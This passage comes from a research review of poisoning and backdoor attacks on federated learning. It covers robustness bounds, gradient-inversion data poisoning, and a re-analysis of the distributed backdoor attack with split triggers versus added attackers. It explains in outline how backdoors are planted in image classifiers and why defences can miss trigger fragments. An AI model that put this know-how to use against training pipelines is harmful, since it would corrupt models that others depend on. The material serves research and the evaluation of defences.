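The same paper also gives a result that favours large systems. If F of N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model stays closer to the honest average than F/(N − F) times the largest difference between two honest users. With 20% malicious, that factor is 0.25, and with 0.1% it is 0.001. The harm that no defence can rule out is therefore much smaller when attackers are a small share of users, and it also shrinks as honest users agree more closely. This is only a lower bound, and an actual defence may do much worse.

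Deep neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, because different parameter values can produce the same behaviour. Farhadkhani and colleagues could apply it only to a network's last layer, with the other layers fixed. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whole networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. Their attacker computes a harmful gradient, then searches for images and labels that would produce nearly the same gradient, much as privacy attackers reconstruct clients' images from honest updates.

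A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, far fewer than a network has parameters, so a poisoned image can only approximate the malicious gradient, and the attack is generally weaker than sending that gradient directly. Still, Bouaziz and colleagues reduced networks to the accuracy of random guessing by poisoning as little as 1% of the data. The attacker had to see the model's current parameters and create new poisoned images at every training step.

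Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude attackers who can read the model but change only the training data, reasoning that anyone who can read the model on a device can also alter its updates. That may hold for a locked-down phone app. But such an attacker could exist in a system that sends every client a readable global model and also verifies that clients run the correct training program. For that system, it would not be safe to assume that data poisoners are numerous but weak.

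### Splitting a trigger or adding attackers

An unequal comparison can mislead researchers for years. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues published in 2020, several malicious clients each train on one piece of a trigger, such as one of four short bars in the corner of a photograph. At test time, the attacker shows the model the whole trigger. Xie and colleagues reported that the resulting backdoor was more effective, lasted longer and was harder to detect than one planted by a single attacker who trains on the whole trigger. Many later attacks build on the idea, and *FedSurrogate* repeats the claim that the backdoor lasts longer.

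The comparison changed both the trigger and the number of attackers, because the distributed attack split the trigger among four attackers instead of giving the whole trigger to one. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, examined 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers each using the whole trigger. They then ran this comparison in 875 simulated training runs on image classifiers. In the main setting, the data was divided among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution (α = 0.5), and the server sampled ten clients per round.

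Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions of the attack had the same opportunity to tune their training.

Lian and colleagues also imitated the original attack, in which each attacker sends one scaled-up update. After 100 honest rounds, four attackers with one piece of the trigger each had kept 8.5 points more success than a single attacker who sent one update, much as Xie and colleagues had reported. But four attackers with the whole trigger had kept 22.8 points more. A single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four with the whole trigger, so it apparently did better than the four with pieces. Most of the reported advantage came from sending four malicious updates instead of one.

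Splitting the trigger helped in some layouts. On CIFAR-10, with a standard ResNet-18 network, the split trigger was 16.6 points better than the whole one after 100 honest rounds when its bars were in the four corners of the image. It was 9.6 points worse when the bars were close together, as in the original design.

Tuning could also reverse a result. Lian and colleagues first set the attackers' training length to what worked for the whole trigger. With that setting, the split trigger did up to 56 points worse than the whole trigger on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. When each version used its best of three training lengths, the split trigger did slightly better. Tuning a new attack carefully but running older ones with borrowed settings can produce the same kind of false difference.

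In models trained on pieces of the trigger, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defence could therefore pass a test with the whole trigger and still leave a working piece behind. This didn't happen with the three repair methods that Lian and colleagues tried, but none of 15 published papers that used DBA as a test case had checked for it. Four of those papers didn't report how many clients carried out the attack, and eight didn't specify whether the attackers joined every round or had to wait for the server to select them.

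That last omission matters a great deal for DBA. The original image experiments that repeated the attack over many rounds included all the attackers in every round. Lian and colleagues report that the benchmark *BackFed* gave split and whole triggers equal shares of attackers and found the split version weaker. *BackFed* attributes DBA's weakness under random sampling to the attackers no longer taking part at the same time.

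Persistence is poorly documented too. Twelve of the 19 studies didn't measure the backdoor after the attackers stopped, so they couldn't show how long it lasted.

Lian and colleagues repeated each configuration with only five random starting points, and they added the tests of other layouts after seeing the main results. Their setting is also far from a deployed system. Four of their 100 clients are malicious, and with ten clients per round, about 35% of rounds include at least one of them. In the example with a million clients, only about one round in 200 would include at least two attackers, so the pieces of a split trigger would rarely arrive in the same round.
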